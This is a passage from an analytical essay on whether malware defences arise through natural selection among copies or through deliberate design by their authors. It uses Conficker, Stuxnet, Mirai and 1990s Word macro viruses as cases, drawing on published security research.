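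The number of infected machines kept growing for more than a year and a half after the last update. Most countries reached their peak around the end of 2010, when, according to Asghari and colleagues, the worm was running out of vulnerable machines. After the peak, the median decay rate (γ) was 0.009 per week, so the number fell by 37% a year, or by half about every 18 months. In the slowest countries it fell by about 23% a year and in the fastest by more than 50%.

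Other counts used different methods, so they do not form a single series:

- For October 2009, Piscitello gives an estimate of about seven million systems with A, B or C.
- Asghari and colleagues put the number at nearly a million machines six years after the outbreak.
- DomainTools, which collects data on internet domains, reported that nearly seven years after the worm appeared, over 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely calling in.

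Asghari told a reporter, in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, that the remaining users "might remain infected forever".

### Did any new defence appear?

Nobody seems to have reported one. Piscitello's table from May 2010 ends with E, and Asghari and colleagues mention no later variant in 2015.

The sinkhole logs recorded when a machine had called and from which address, but they did not contain the worm's code, so they could not have revealed a new defence directly. A new defence could still have affected the rate of decline. If some copies had become much harder to remove, they would have made up a growing share of the survivors, and the decline would have slowed. Asghari and colleagues found a steady rate instead. This is only weak evidence against a new defence, because a rare new variant would not have affected the curve within four years.

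The sinkhole counts would also have missed any copy that stopped calling the rendezvous domains. Once the authors had gone, these calls brought a copy no benefit and gave away the machine's address to defenders. A copying error that broke the calling routine would have made the copy harder to find, and an error can break a routine much more easily than it can build one. The researchers would have counted such copies as cleaned.

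Silent copies probably had little advantage, though. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers whose machines appeared in data such as the sinkhole logs. Asghari and colleagues found no significant difference between the decline in infections in these countries and the decline elsewhere (p = 0.54), so appearing in the logs apparently did not make a machine much more likely to be cleaned.

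Conficker's defences also had gaps that its authors could have closed. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of material about the worm, records that in March 2009 the antivirus company BitDefender put a removal tool on a new site that the worm did not block. C's blocklist included the fragment "defender", which covered the company's usual name but not the new site's name, "bdtools". Adding another fragment would have been easy, but nobody was updating the worm after April, and there is no report of a copy that acquired the fragment by itself.

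### Too little variation, too little time or too little pressure?

The absence of new defences could mean that copies of Conficker hardly ever differed in what they did, that useful differences had too little time to spread, or that they did too little to help a copy survive.

Weak selection and lack of time would be enough to explain why Conficker did not evolve better self-protection after 2010. Suppose one copy in a million had accidentally become impossible to remove but spread no better than the rest. If the other copies halved every 18 months, it would take about 30 years for that copy to make up half the population, and its computer would be scrapped long before then. Whether a copy survived also depended mostly on the computer's owner. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it infected, so people with infected machines seem to have been less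 likely than others to replace or upgrade them. A copy on a neglected machine lasted longer, but its offspring did not inherit that advantage.

The period of growth up to 2010 is a better test, because copies were still multiplying quickly and a small advantage could have built up. The best example is the bug in the random number generator, which kept the worm from searching three-quarters of the internet. The advantage of a copy without the bug would have increased as the original ran out of victims, since many vulnerable machines would have been in the part the original could not search. Yet in September 2009, ten months into the outbreak, Porras and colleagues still described the bug as common to A and B. Lack of selection pressure cannot explain why no such copy took over, and lack of time is not a convincing explanation either, given how fast A spread on its first day.

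Too little variation is therefore the most likely explanation for the early period. Copying errors are rare and usually break a program, and Conficker may have been especially fragile. It spread in a packed form, with two layers that it had to undo before it could run, so a small error in the file could have damaged much more than one instruction.

A small error may not have been able to fix the bug, and if none could, the bug shows less about variation. Useful variants may also have existed without anyone noticing them. Porras and colleagues mention that Conficker's authors kept releasing files with different fingerprints, and a copy with an accidental change could easily have been lost among these. But a copy that searched the whole internet would have been hard to miss, because it would have attacked addresses that A and B never tried, some of which probably belonged to researchers.

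## What do Stuxnet's concealment and built-in limits show?

Most of Conficker's defences helped its copies survive. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, also had features that made it spread less. Selection for copying should remove such features, so they are useful for finding evidence of deliberate design.

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm in June 2010. Symantec published a detailed study, *Stuxnet Dossier*, by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien, in 2011. Ralph Langner, who works on the security of industrial control systems, published another, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, in 2013.

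The plant enriched uranium gas in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders run by small industrial computers called controllers. Engineers usually program controllers from Windows computers, many of which have no internet connection. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers through local networks and USB sticks until it reached one with the right Siemens software, then put its sabotage code on the controllers. According to Langner, it raised the speed of the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. He thinks the aim was to wear the centrifuges out early and leave the engineers baffled. Nobody has published how many controllers it infected, so the damage is uncertain.

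No government has openly claimed responsibility for Stuxnet, but WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) describes a widespread belief that the United States and Israel were behind it. CyberScoop, citing independent reports, also names them. David Sanger of the New York Times reported on the operation in June 2012, and Langner guesses that he had five to ten high-ranking officials as sources. These reports are strong evidence, while clues in the code are much weaker. Symantec discusses two details that might allude to Jewish history, but warns that attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else.

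Symantec thinks Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. People clearly wrote it, but that does not show that they wrote each of its protective traits.

### Hiding on Windows computers

Before it installed itself, Stuxnet checked for security products from nine companies. The product and its version determined which trusted program the worm would hide inside, which was sometimes the security product itself. If Stuxnet found certain old versions of the security product eTrust, it gave up. An author who had tested the worm against each product could easily have written these rules. They are harder to explain by selection, as Conficker's blocklists are, because each rule helps only on computers with one particular product. Giving up also leaves a machine uninfected, which makes sense only if raising an alarm there would be worse.

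Stuxnet gave some of its files the same dates as other Windows files, and it hid its files on USB sticks from anyone who looked at the contents. Selection could favour worms that hide their files, since people delete files they don't recognise. But Symantec found that the component that hid files on USB sticks was missing from the June 2009 variant and present in the March 2010 variant, along with several other large new components. By the earlier test, this suggests that a programmer designed the component.

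The stolen certificates are even clearer evidence of design. Newer versions of Windows may refuse a driver (a program that runs deep inside the system) unless a known company has signed it. Stuxnet's drivers carried valid signatures from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Verisign, the issuer of both certificates, revoked Realtek's on 16 July 2010, and the antivirus company ESET found a driver signed with JMicron's the next day. Symantec suggests that a thief may have physically entered both companies, which were close to each other.

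As with Conficker's signed updates, copying errors would practically never produce a valid signature. Stuxnet could not have picked one up by accident from another program either, because a signature is valid only for the exact file it was made for.

### Why would a worm deceive a plant's operators?

Stuxnet also hid the sabotage from the people who ran the plant. An early version closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, date this version to November 2007 at the latest. According to Langner, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before the attack and replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. The operators saw these normal values on their screens, and any automatic alarms received them too.

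The studies disagree about how the later version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, produced false readings. Symantec says this version recorded the normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, the later version suspended the controller's own program during the attack, and the speeds in the controller's memory stayed at their last normal values because nothing updated them. A screen that showed the speeds would have looked normal in either case, but if Langner is right, the false readings were partly a side effect. The recording in the earlier version is therefore better evidence of deliberate deception.

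Selection among copies of Stuxnet might favor those that deceive the operators. If operators notice that their centrifuges are misbehaving, they may examine their computers and find the worm, so a copy that hides the sabotage could last longer than one that doesn't.

However, a copy that did no sabotage at all would be even safer. Langner found that an infected controller contained only the sabotage code, which could not copy the worm, so the sabotage did not help Stuxnet spread. A small copying error could have disabled the sabotage, whereas a convincing disguise would take many changes that work together. Selection would therefore have been much more likely to remove the sabotage than to hide it.

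Selection for hiding the sabotage would also have acted on very few copies. The later version attacked only controllers connected to at least 33 devices that set motor speeds and were made by either of two companies, one in Tehran and one in Finland. By September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, and probably only a tiny fraction of them had anything to do with a plant that used such controllers. On the rest, a copy that hid the sabotage badly would have done just as well as one that hid it well.

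The pressure attack also required detailed knowledge of how the plant's valves, sensors and alarms worked together, which no copy of the worm could have gained by spreading between office computers. Langner also argues that the developers must have tested the attacks on working centrifuges with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently.

### Limits on its own spread

Symantec's analysis, which mainly covers the March 2010 variant, confirms two often-cited limits. Stuxnet deleted its files from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers. After 24 June 2012, it would not install itself on another computer or copy itself to another stick.

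Stuxnet also stopped spreading from an infected computer to USB sticks after 21 days. It did not infect computers that had a certain marker in their settings, perhaps to protect the machines of the worm's creators. It could use the same Windows flaw as Conficker, but only against computers whose antivirus data was more than a year out of date. Langner found that Stuxnet, unlike Conficker, never attacked random internet addresses and tried only computers on the same network.

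These limits did not keep the worm inside Iran. Symantec saw infections in more than 155 countries, and Langner thinks contractors carried the worm from Natanz to their other customers on their laptops. Since Stuxnet sent the names and addresses of infected computers to its operators, he concludes that they expected it to spread beyond the target and accepted this. He also thinks they worried less about discovery as time went on. A wish for secrecy may therefore only partly explain the limits. Stuxnet's developers may also have wanted to avoid needless infections, or to keep the worm from spreading for years after they had finished with it.

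To see how much a cap could slow a worm's spread, suppose that each infected computer infects one USB stick, and that each stick would visit six new computers if nobody removed the worm. In the fifth round, the worm would infect 7,776 new computers without a cap, but 243 with a cap of three per stick. The real difference was probably smaller, because Stuxnet also spread through networks. Symantec found long chains in which one computer infected only one other. It attributes these partly to the limits, but thinks the small number of recovered samples was a more important reason.

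A copying error could also have removed a limit fairly easily, by breaking a check and leaving the rest of the worm intact. If some copies of Stuxnet had lost a check this way, they should have become more common.

A trait that reduces copying is evidence against selection, but it does not have to be deliberate. The bug in Conficker's random number generator also reduced copying, and its authors probably did not know about it. Stuxnet's limits look deliberate because the worm checked for them and acted on the result, for instance by deleting its files from a USB stick. Stuxnet's authors also kept the final date and several other limits in a block of settings that they could change without rewriting the program. In the April 2010 variant, which is otherwise almost identical to the March one, they postponed the date on which the worm would stop spreading by USB stick.

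Stuxnet's end date also worked without any help from the operators. Iran blocked connections to their servers in August 2010, and Langner points out that the operators could no longer control the worm after that. Conficker had no end date and was still infecting new machines long after its creators had gone silent.

### Could selection have favoured restraint?

Restraint can help a parasite spread. A strain that multiplies quickly may kill its host before infecting many others, so a milder strain can infect more hosts in total. The textbook example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years milder strains had become the most common, because rabbits that took longer to die gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others.

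The same could happen with worms as with the hobbyists' slow variant described earlier. If one variant infects ten computers a week and administrators remove it after three weeks, it infects 30 computers. If another infects only two a week but nobody notices it for half a year, it infects 52. A variant's success depends on how many copies each copy leaves over its whole life, not on how fast it makes them.

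The cap of three computers per stick might have helped in this way. A stick that keeps infecting computers may eventually reach someone who notices, traces the infection back to an office and cleans every computer there, so a copy that stopped earlier would have protected its relatives in that office. But a bigger danger for Stuxnet was that a security company would get a sample, which, as with Conficker, would hurt copies with and without the cap equally. A copy without the cap would have benefited from the cap on other copies and from its own extra infections, so the cap would probably still have been a disadvantage.

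The final date is much harder to explain by selection. Until June 2012 the check had no effect, so copies with it spread just as well as copies without it. Afterwards, copies with it could not infect any more computers. A slow parasite has fewer offspring now but more later, whereas the date check never helps a copy spread. The date is therefore better evidence of design than the cap.

To show that selection produced the cap, researchers would need to find copies with and without it from the same release, and show that the capped copies left more descendants in several separate networks.

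Stuxnet is one of the few worms for which this count is possible, because every copy contained a dated log of the computers its ancestors had infected. Symantec used the logs of 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The samples belonged to three variants, each built from source code at a different time. The first variant infected a computer in one of the five organisations 12 hours after it was built. Symantec mentions no copy in which an error had broken the cap or the date check, though it was not looking for one.

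The logs also contain a possible case of drift, in which one variant gets ahead by luck. The March 2010 variant caused 69% of the traced infections, far more than the almost identical April variant, even though the April variant could spread by USB stick for longer. Symantec suggests that the March variant may have started in a part of the target organisation with weaker security, or that the samples do not represent all infections. If the two variants had differed in a more important way, it would have been easy to mistake the March variant's lead for the result of a better design.

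If an error had broken the date check in some copies of Stuxnet, those copies could have kept spreading after June 2012, when the others were set to stop, and their logs would contain later infections. Symantec's samples could not have included any such copies, because it had collected them by February 2011. A late date in a log would not be enough to show that the check was broken, because Stuxnet relied on each computer's clock, and an undamaged copy could have spread on a computer with the wrong date. Researchers would also have to find the error in the code.

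Other worms also had traits that reduced copying. WannaCry had a kill switch, a check for a web domain that could make the worm stop, and Conficker A avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. WeLiveSecurity's *Malware Trying to Avoid Some Countries* (2009), a post on ESET's news site, describes Conficker's check and a similar one in Swizzor, an unrelated piece of malware. Some versions of Swizzor did not run if the computer's main language was Russian. Such a check may protect the malware's creators, but it doesn't help the copies.

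The keyboard check is weaker evidence than Stuxnet's final date. Only a small share of the world's computers had a Ukrainian keyboard layout, so a copy of Conficker A that had lost the check would have gained few extra victims. Any such copies might have stayed too rare for anyone to notice.

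## Why do separate malware families share the same defences?

Conficker and Swizzor were unrelated, yet both avoided computers with certain language settings. Other kinds of self-protection recur across many more malware families, which are groups of variants descended from one original program. If many families arrived at the same defence separately, something would seem to push malware towards self-protection no matter who writes it. But malware writers may also have copied one another, so a defence shared by many families could have come from a single programmer.

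### The same defences over thirty years

Many other malware families interfere with Windows' own tools, as Conficker does. *Correlation of biological and computer viruses through evolutionary game theory* (Kostadimas, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2021) describes Virlock, a 2014 virus that scrambled people's files and demanded money to restore them. It also switched off the Windows task manager, which people use to stop unwanted programs.

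Conficker closed the flaw it had come in through, and in 2016 Mirai similarly shut down the remote-login services it had used to get in. Mirai also stopped competing malware, including a family called Qbot and other variants of Mirai. It infected small devices such as security cameras and home routers, mostly by trying common factory passwords, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) estimates that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and 600,000 at its peak.

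Malware was already removing rivals in the late 1980s, when DenZuk overwrote copies of another virus. In early 2004 the email worm Netsky deleted two other email worms, Bagle and Mydoom, from the computers it infected. The three worms' writers left insults for each other in their code, and later versions of Bagle tried to keep Netsky out in return. Sven Jaschan, a teenager arrested by German police that May, admitted writing Netsky and another worm, Sasser. In 2010 criminals who bought SpyEye, a kit for stealing bank logins, could turn on an option that removed its older competitor, Zeus.

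### Working out the same answer

The people who wrote these programs faced similar problems. A criminal who uses somebody's computer to steal logins or attack websites earns less if another criminal is using it too, and a second program makes the owner more likely to notice something wrong. Removing the rival program is an obvious answer, and closing the way in keeps the next one out. Several people could have thought of this independently.

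Conficker's and Mirai's methods also differed more than one would expect from copied code. Conficker put a filter in front of a faulty Windows function and let other Conficker machines through. Mirai ran on devices that did not use Windows, and it shut the services down altogether.

Malware authors can also copy ideas without copying code. An author who wants to remove a particular rival has to know about it, and has probably taken it apart to learn how to recognise it. Mirai's authors very likely knew Qbot well. Antonakakis and colleagues regard Mirai as a development of Qbot, and Mirai's list of factory passwords included most of Qbot's. A rule for removing a particular rival is therefore good evidence of design but poor evidence that the author thought of the idea independently.

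Mirai's early history also looks planned. Antonakakis and colleagues examined 24 copies uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, before Mirai's source code became public. In mid-September 2016, Mirai began deleting its own file and disguising its running process. A copy from 29 September blocked the route used to infect the device and aggressively shut down competing malware. The source code appeared on a hackers' forum the next day, allowing anyone to start a botnet with the same passwords. Perhaps Mirai's creators added these defences because they expected more competitors, but competition from Qbot was already reason enough.

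### Copied code

For *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero collected the source code of 456 pieces of malware from 428 families, dating from 1975 to 2016, and searched it for passages that occurred in more than one program. One method compared the structure of the code, so it could recognise a passage even if everything in it had been renamed, but 87% of its 7,655 matches among C and C++ programs were false. The other method compared the text directly. About 6% of its matches were false, but it missed passages that had been reworded. After the researchers removed the false matches, each method still had more than 900 copied passages among 115 programs.

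Some of the copied passages were defences. The bots Hunatchab and Branko contained the same list of antivirus programs to disable and the same code for stopping them. Without the source code, this might have looked like convergence, since both authors would have met the same antivirus products. The longest copied passage, 22,709 lines shared by the Cairuh worm and a botnet program called Hexbot, contained a packer, a tool that compresses or scrambles a program, making it harder for scanners to recognise.

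The researchers sorted 200 of the copied passages by hand. Seventeen helped malware avoid analysis or disable scanners, while 96 were for breaking in, spreading or attacking the victim. Malware authors clearly copied some defences, but this sample cannot show what share of the families with a given defence got it by copying, because it leaves out defences that authors wrote themselves.

The study may have overestimated or underestimated the amount of copying. It covered only about 2.4% of known families, so it must have missed many links. But researchers can usually get source code only after someone has published or leaked it, when other malware authors can get it too, so copying may be rarer among families whose source stayed private. Most of the copying was between programs written within four years of each other, which may mean that they had the same author or came from groups that shared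 code.

Published source code can produce a great many variants, as a 2005 study cited by Calleja and colleagues found for two families of bots, Agobot and SDBot. Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, lists five leaks of source code for botnets of small devices between 2008 and 2016, ending with Mirai. Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes criminal groups fighting over home routers with programs built mainly from the code of Mirai, Qbot and Kaiten.

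After Mirai's release, Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 different samples. They found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, which suggests that many people were running their own versions. Between November 2016 and February 2017 they saw 48 new sets of usernames and passwords. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) covers four of Mirai's descendants: Satori, Mukashi, Moobot and Sonic. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, factory passwords are still an easy way into many devices, nearly ten years after Mirai's release.

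Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared defences. Two programmers may both disable antivirus software because it helps them, but they have no such reason to make the same unusual error. Conficker's copy of MD6, for example, contained the same buffer overflow as the original from Rivest's group.

*MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a larger scale, using the source code of 6,032 pieces of Windows malware from GitHub, dated between 2000 and 2025. One type of programming error appeared in 65% of the 20 programs that had reused the most code from Mydoom, but in only 7.1% of all the C and C++ programs.

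If these figures hold generally, finding the error multiplies the odds that a program borrowed from Mydoom by about nine. But if only one program in a hundred borrows from Mydoom, a program with the error still has only about a one in twelve chance of having done so. The researchers also looked for a second error, but it added nothing, since programs with both errors were only about eight times as common among the 20 as in general. To be confident that a program borrowed from Mydoom, an analyst would need several errors that rarely occur together by chance.

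### How many origins?

Birds, bats, insects and the extinct pterosaurs evolved wings separately. Biologists count this as four origins of flight. The roughly ten thousand species of birds count as one origin because they inherited their wings from a common ancestor.

The number of malware families that share a defence can be larger than the number of times that defence arose independently. Suppose that ten families patch the security hole they entered through, and that seven of them derive from one leaked program that already did this. Those seven count as one origin, and the other three add at most three more, so there are at most four. The true number could be lower, because two of the remaining three may share code that nobody has noticed or have the same author. If the leaked program did not patch the hole and the seven families derived from it each added this defence separately, there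 could be as many as ten origins.

A shared defence is more surprising when more authors came up with it independently. Suppose that half of all malware authors would close the security hole their malware used to get in out of habit, even if doing so brought no advantage. The chance that four independent authors would all do so is 1 in 16, while for ten it is 1 in 1,024. Ten families with this defence are much weaker evidence that it brings an advantage if forty unrelated families lack it.

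Malware listed under separate names may not have been developed independently. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Fortinet concluded that one person wrote the botnet programs Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* describes someone who published the source code of seven Mirai variants in 2018 to prove that researchers had classified them wrongly. Avast found that the variants differed little from the original Mirai. Programs that do different things can also share an author, as Netsky and Sasser do.

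DenZuk, Netsky, SpyEye and Mirai worked so differently that their code for removing rivals was probably written separately each time. Kaiten, the oldest of the three main bodies of router malware code, might be a fifth case. Trend Micro says that recent Kaiten variants remove competing malware, but they appeared when Mirai's code was already available, so their writers could have copied the feature from it. Four or five separate inventions in about thirty years show that people keep finding this defence worth writing, though each time the author must have known what the rival was.

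### What lasts gets imitated

Malware writers' choices may depend partly on what happened to earlier malware. Scanners and users remove some versions quickly, and malware writers can see which ones last and copy them. If this explains the shared defences, we should find many failed alternatives, and the successful defences should become more common over time.

Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares the history of malware to the way one plant community replaces another after a fire or a storm. He assembled the dates of 8,530 families and major variants first detected between 1986 and 2013, and divided them into viruses, macro viruses, worms and Trojans. (A Trojan is a malicious program that does not copy itself and usually relies on tricking someone into running it.) He measured diversity with a formula from ecology:

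N = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of new malware of type i. N is 4 when all four types are equally common and 1 when only one exists. N peaked between 2000 and 2002, then fell as Trojans became dominant.

Smith attributes much of this to changes in the environment. Many early viruses spread on floppy disks and declined when people stopped using the disks. Macro viruses declined after Microsoft made Office ask before running macros. The floppy-disk viruses are good evidence that conditions can eliminate a technique, because even a much better disguise would not have kept them spreading without the disks.

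However, Smith counted new families and variants, so his figures show what people were writing, not how long it survived. Malware writers may have moved to Trojans because viruses had stopped working, or because Trojans were better for stealing money.

*On the Evolution of Malware Species* (Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou, 2012) uses a better record of survival, the WildList, a monthly list of malware that contributors had found on real users' computers. The ten largest families made up 38.46% of the entries in July 1993 and 77.42% in 2010, while the share of the three largest rose from 24.04% to 40.81%. Netsky, Bagle and SDBot were among the families with the most entries over the whole period. Vlachos and colleagues conclude that it had become better to extend a well-maintained family than to write a new one.

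This explanation is plausible, but the WildList does not record how many computers each variant infected. A family whose developers released a new version every week would fill much of the list even if each version infected only a few computers. SDBot's source code was public, so anyone could add to its total. The list also does not show which defences each variant had.

Mirai's descendants can be compared more directly. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the size of 33 groups of them from how often customers of one large American internet provider looked up the addresses of each group's control servers. One group kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th. The group with the highest peak showed no changes. Another group briefly used rendezvous domains similar to Conficker's. The figures cover only a few months and one provider, but there is little reason in them to think that the versions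 that changed most did best.

Scanners also miss much old code, so malware writers have less reason to change it. Li and colleagues found that programs from 2010, 2016 and 2021 had reused parts of XOR-USB, a program from 2009. Some had not renamed the parts they took, yet more than seventy scanners failed to detect them. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a thesis on how attackers behave, Griffioen (2022) likewise reports a surprising lack of sophistication and evolution.

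### Selection among what?

Selection might act on single copies of a program, on variants, on families or on techniques.

Selection among individual copies is the least likely explanation for these shared defences, because much malware does not pass changes from one copy to the next. In the original Mirai, an infected device searched for new victims and reported them to a server, and a separate program run by the operators then logged in and installed Mirai. If one device's copy had somehow acquired a useful change, the next victim would still have received the operators' version. Trojans do not copy themselves, and by Smith's figures they made up 87% of the malware that Symantec detected in 2013.

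Griffioen and Doerr (2020), in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, give another reason to look beyond the copies to the operators who release them. They recorded 300 million attempts to infect 7,500 decoy devices and found that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators did not keep starting new infections. In the simplest model, each infected device infects R others on average, with R below 1, so if the operators infect s devices, the total number of infections is s / (1 − R). If R is 0.8 and the operators start with 1,000 devices, the total is 5,000. A variant that spreads much less well, with an R of 0.5, reaches 20,000 if its operators start with 10,000.

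Variants inherit from one another. Antonakakis and colleagues arranged Mirai's password lists in a family tree, with the list from the published source code as the common ancestor. But a person made each new list and could see how well the previous one had worked, which is the trial and choice described earlier.

A malware family leaves descendants when someone builds a new family from its code, as seems to have happened with Zeus and KINS, two banking programs in which Calleja and colleagues found 37 shared passages. How many descendants it leaves depends heavily on whether its source code becomes public. Mirai's practice of removing rival malware became common after September 2016 partly because it was in the code that many people were copying. Mirai's mistakes spread in the same way. Its search for new victims left an unusual mark in network traffic, which Antonakakis and colleagues used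 to recognise it, and Griffioen and Doerr used a flaw in its random number generator to track infections. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a useless or harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. So a defence found in dozens of Mirai's descendants may have spread because it was useful or only because it was copied with the rest of the code.

The idea of selection applies best to techniques, which meet its three requirements. A technique such as hiding on a floppy disk or removing a rival can pass between programs that share no code, because malware authors imitate what they see. Griffioen and Doerr found that Mirai's authors copied their competitors' strategies. Techniques that stop working also disappear, whatever their authors would like.

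In this kind of selection, however, people do the copying and think up the variations. Although Smith described malware in ecological terms, he wrote that every new variant found so far was "human designed", and he did not count the scrambled copies that polymorphic viruses make as new variants. Kostadimas and colleagues use the word "mutant" both for such copies and for versions that an author has deliberately improved, which hides the difference.

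The evidence for selection among techniques is also stronger for broad types of malware than for self-protection. Floppy-disk viruses, for example, disappeared because they lost their means of spreading. To show that selection made a defence such as removing rivals common, researchers would have to compare families with and without it, counting families built from the same source only once. They would also have to find that families with the defence lasted longer and that other malware authors then copied it. None of these studies made that comparison.

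## Did the Word macro viruses of the 1990s evolve without authors?

Programmers wrote, copied or chose almost all the changes described so far. In the late 1990s, though, viruses that spread through Microsoft Word documents kept changing while nobody was working on them. They are the best candidate in the history of malware for evolution without authors.

A macro is a small program that runs inside an application such as Word, usually to automate repetitive work. Word documents could contain macros, and Word's macro language, WordBasic, let a macro copy itself and other macros from one file to another. A macro virus is a set of one or more macros that spreads this way. When someone opened an infected document, the virus typically copied its macros into the template that Word loads at startup, and then into other documents that the person opened or saved.

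Concept, the first macro virus to spread among the public, appeared in the summer of 1995, and there were about 5,000 macro viruses four years later, according to *Throwback Thursday* (Muttik, 1999). *Big Macro Attack* reports that macro viruses accounted for 80% of virus attacks in a 1997 survey of companies.

### Brittle and mushy programs

David Chess, who worked on viruses at IBM, compared ordinary viruses to eggshells, which break when pressed out of shape, and macro viruses to clay, which takes the new shape and holds together. His *Mushy Mutating Macros* called machine code "brittle" because viruses written in it are small and compact and nearly every byte matters, so a copying error usually leaves something that no longer spreads. Macro viruses were "mushy", and a damaged copy was often still a working virus.

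Bontchev explains in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* why damaged macro viruses could still spread. Word interpreted macros, carrying out instructions as it read them, so a garbled line did no harm until Word reached it. Many virus writers had also told Word to skip any line that caused an error. Many viruses had the same spreading code in several macros that ran on different occasions, such as when a document was opened or saved, so if one macro broke, the others still worked.

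Bontchev suspects that virus writers repeated the code out of laziness, because pasting it into each macro was easier than writing it once and calling it from the others. If he is right, nobody planned the viruses' resistance to damage. But the original program and every copy had it, so selection among copies did not produce it either.

### What changed by accident

Word's routine for copying macros had a bug. Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, found that if something interrupted the copying, such as someone taking out the floppy disk, Word could garble part of the new copy without any warning. One virus, NPAD, was especially prone to this. Chess counted over 70 variants and thought that corruption had created nearly all of them. Muttik later put the number at about 200, all due to corruption except the original. About half of NPAD's 100 lines were its payload (the part that does something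 other than spread), which rarely ran, so damage to it usually made no difference. According to Muttik, corruption was the main source of new macro viruses in 1997 and 1998.

Other viruses lost whole macros. Rapi put seven macros into each document, but a bug left some of them behind when the user saved with the ordinary Save command. The reduced set soon lost more, until only three remained. This form copied itself without further losses. Bontchev calls this devolution. Because a bug in the original program caused it, it took the same course every time. A version of Rapi that differed from the original only in one of the lost macros could end up as exactly the same reduced form.

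Users sometimes removed parts of a virus. The Johnny virus contained a macro that did nothing except carry a comment from the author. Chess points out that if someone deleted this macro, the rest of the virus continued to spread, and a scanner that relied on the missing macro would have trouble with the new form.

Antivirus programs could have the same effect. DZT consisted of two macros, each of which could spread without the other. If DZT infected a computer that already had Concept, one of its macros replaced a Concept macro of the same name. A scanner that recognized Concept but not DZT then deleted Concept's macros by name, and so deleted that DZT macro too. The other DZT macro remained and spread alone as a new virus, DZT.B. Bontchev found that many scanners on the market would do this.

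Macro viruses could also gain parts. Most of them copied their macros by name, so if a macro was missing and the user had a legitimate one with the same name, the virus copied that one instead. Antivirus researchers called this snatching. A virus called Cebu copied every macro in a document, apparently because its inexperienced author had assumed there would be no others. One customer of Bontchev's company suspected an infection and downloaded ScanProt, a set of macros that Microsoft had released against the Concept virus. ScanProt didn't help against Cebu, which spread ScanProt's macros throughout his documents.

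The 14-year-old boy in Venezuela who wrote the CAP virus tried to prevent it from snatching foreign macros. CAP marked its own macros and copied only those with the mark. But when a foreign macro of the same name replaced one of CAP's, Word sometimes kept the old mark, so CAP copied the foreign macro too.

Researchers called it mating when a virus picked up a macro from another virus. Some versions of the Showoff virus contained a macro that Chess traced to Rapi. In the November 1999 part of his series, Muttik says that many known macro viruses came from a virus mating with ScanProt. Macro viruses could therefore combine useful changes from separate lineages, at least haphazardly, which Conficker could not have done.

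Accidents of this kind were much rarer in machine code, though a few viruses survived them. A bug in Frodo occasionally garbled part of the virus's payload. The damaged copies spread normally but froze the computer when the payload was due to run. CIH infected Windows programs, and most scanners missed the damaged copy mentioned earlier. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that the damage was in a part that CIH did not need for spreading. They also describe a virus called Pinfi that infected worms, which then carried it to new computers. Scanners sometimes missed the infected worms, and Iliopoulos and colleagues think the combination helped both programs survive. They give no figures for how far the damaged CIH or the infected worms spread.

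### How an accident could help a virus

Chess describes how an accidental change might make a macro virus more successful. In this example, a virus has two macros, one that spreads it whenever someone opens a document and one that shows a silly message whenever someone closes a document in March. Every March, many people see the message and remove the virus. One February, somebody with the virus installs a harmless set of macros, one of which has the same name as the message macro and replaces it. The virus still spreads, now with the harmless macro. People who have this form see nothing odd in March, so they keep it.

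Chess calls this "a crude case of natural selection", and it would be one. It closely resembles the invented document virus described earlier, whose joke stopped working after a disk fault. It would also meet Okasha's stricter condition, because the copies that left the most offspring would pass on the silent macro.

The effect could be large. Suppose each March removes 99% of the copies that show the message, the two forms otherwise spread equally well, and there is initially one silent copy for every 10,000 of the original. There would be one for every 100 after the first March, equal numbers after the second, and 100 silent copies for every original after the third. *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList* (2007) dates the macro virus problem to 1996–2000, so there was time for this if the accident happened early enough.

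However, Chess presents this virus as hypothetical and does not name a real one with the same history. He also does not say that his other example, about DZT, happened. If a widely used antivirus program had recognised only one of DZT's two macros, a copy that had lost that macro would have spread better than the full virus until the program's makers updated it.

### Did changed forms overtake their parents?

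Two of the three things that selection needs are well documented for macro viruses. The copies differed, and many of the differences arose by accident, from bugs in Word or in the viruses themselves. Others arose when users deleted or edited macros, usually to get rid of the virus. Muttik notes that most edits left a virus able to spread even when the user was trying to disable it. Such a change is not design, because nobody foresaw that it would produce a new working virus.

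The changes were also heritable. Word copied whatever macros it found, including damaged ones, so the descendants of a corrupted NPAD had the same corruption. Inheritance was less reliable for some viruses. The full version of Rapi often left reduced offspring, so spreading well did not always produce more copies of that version.

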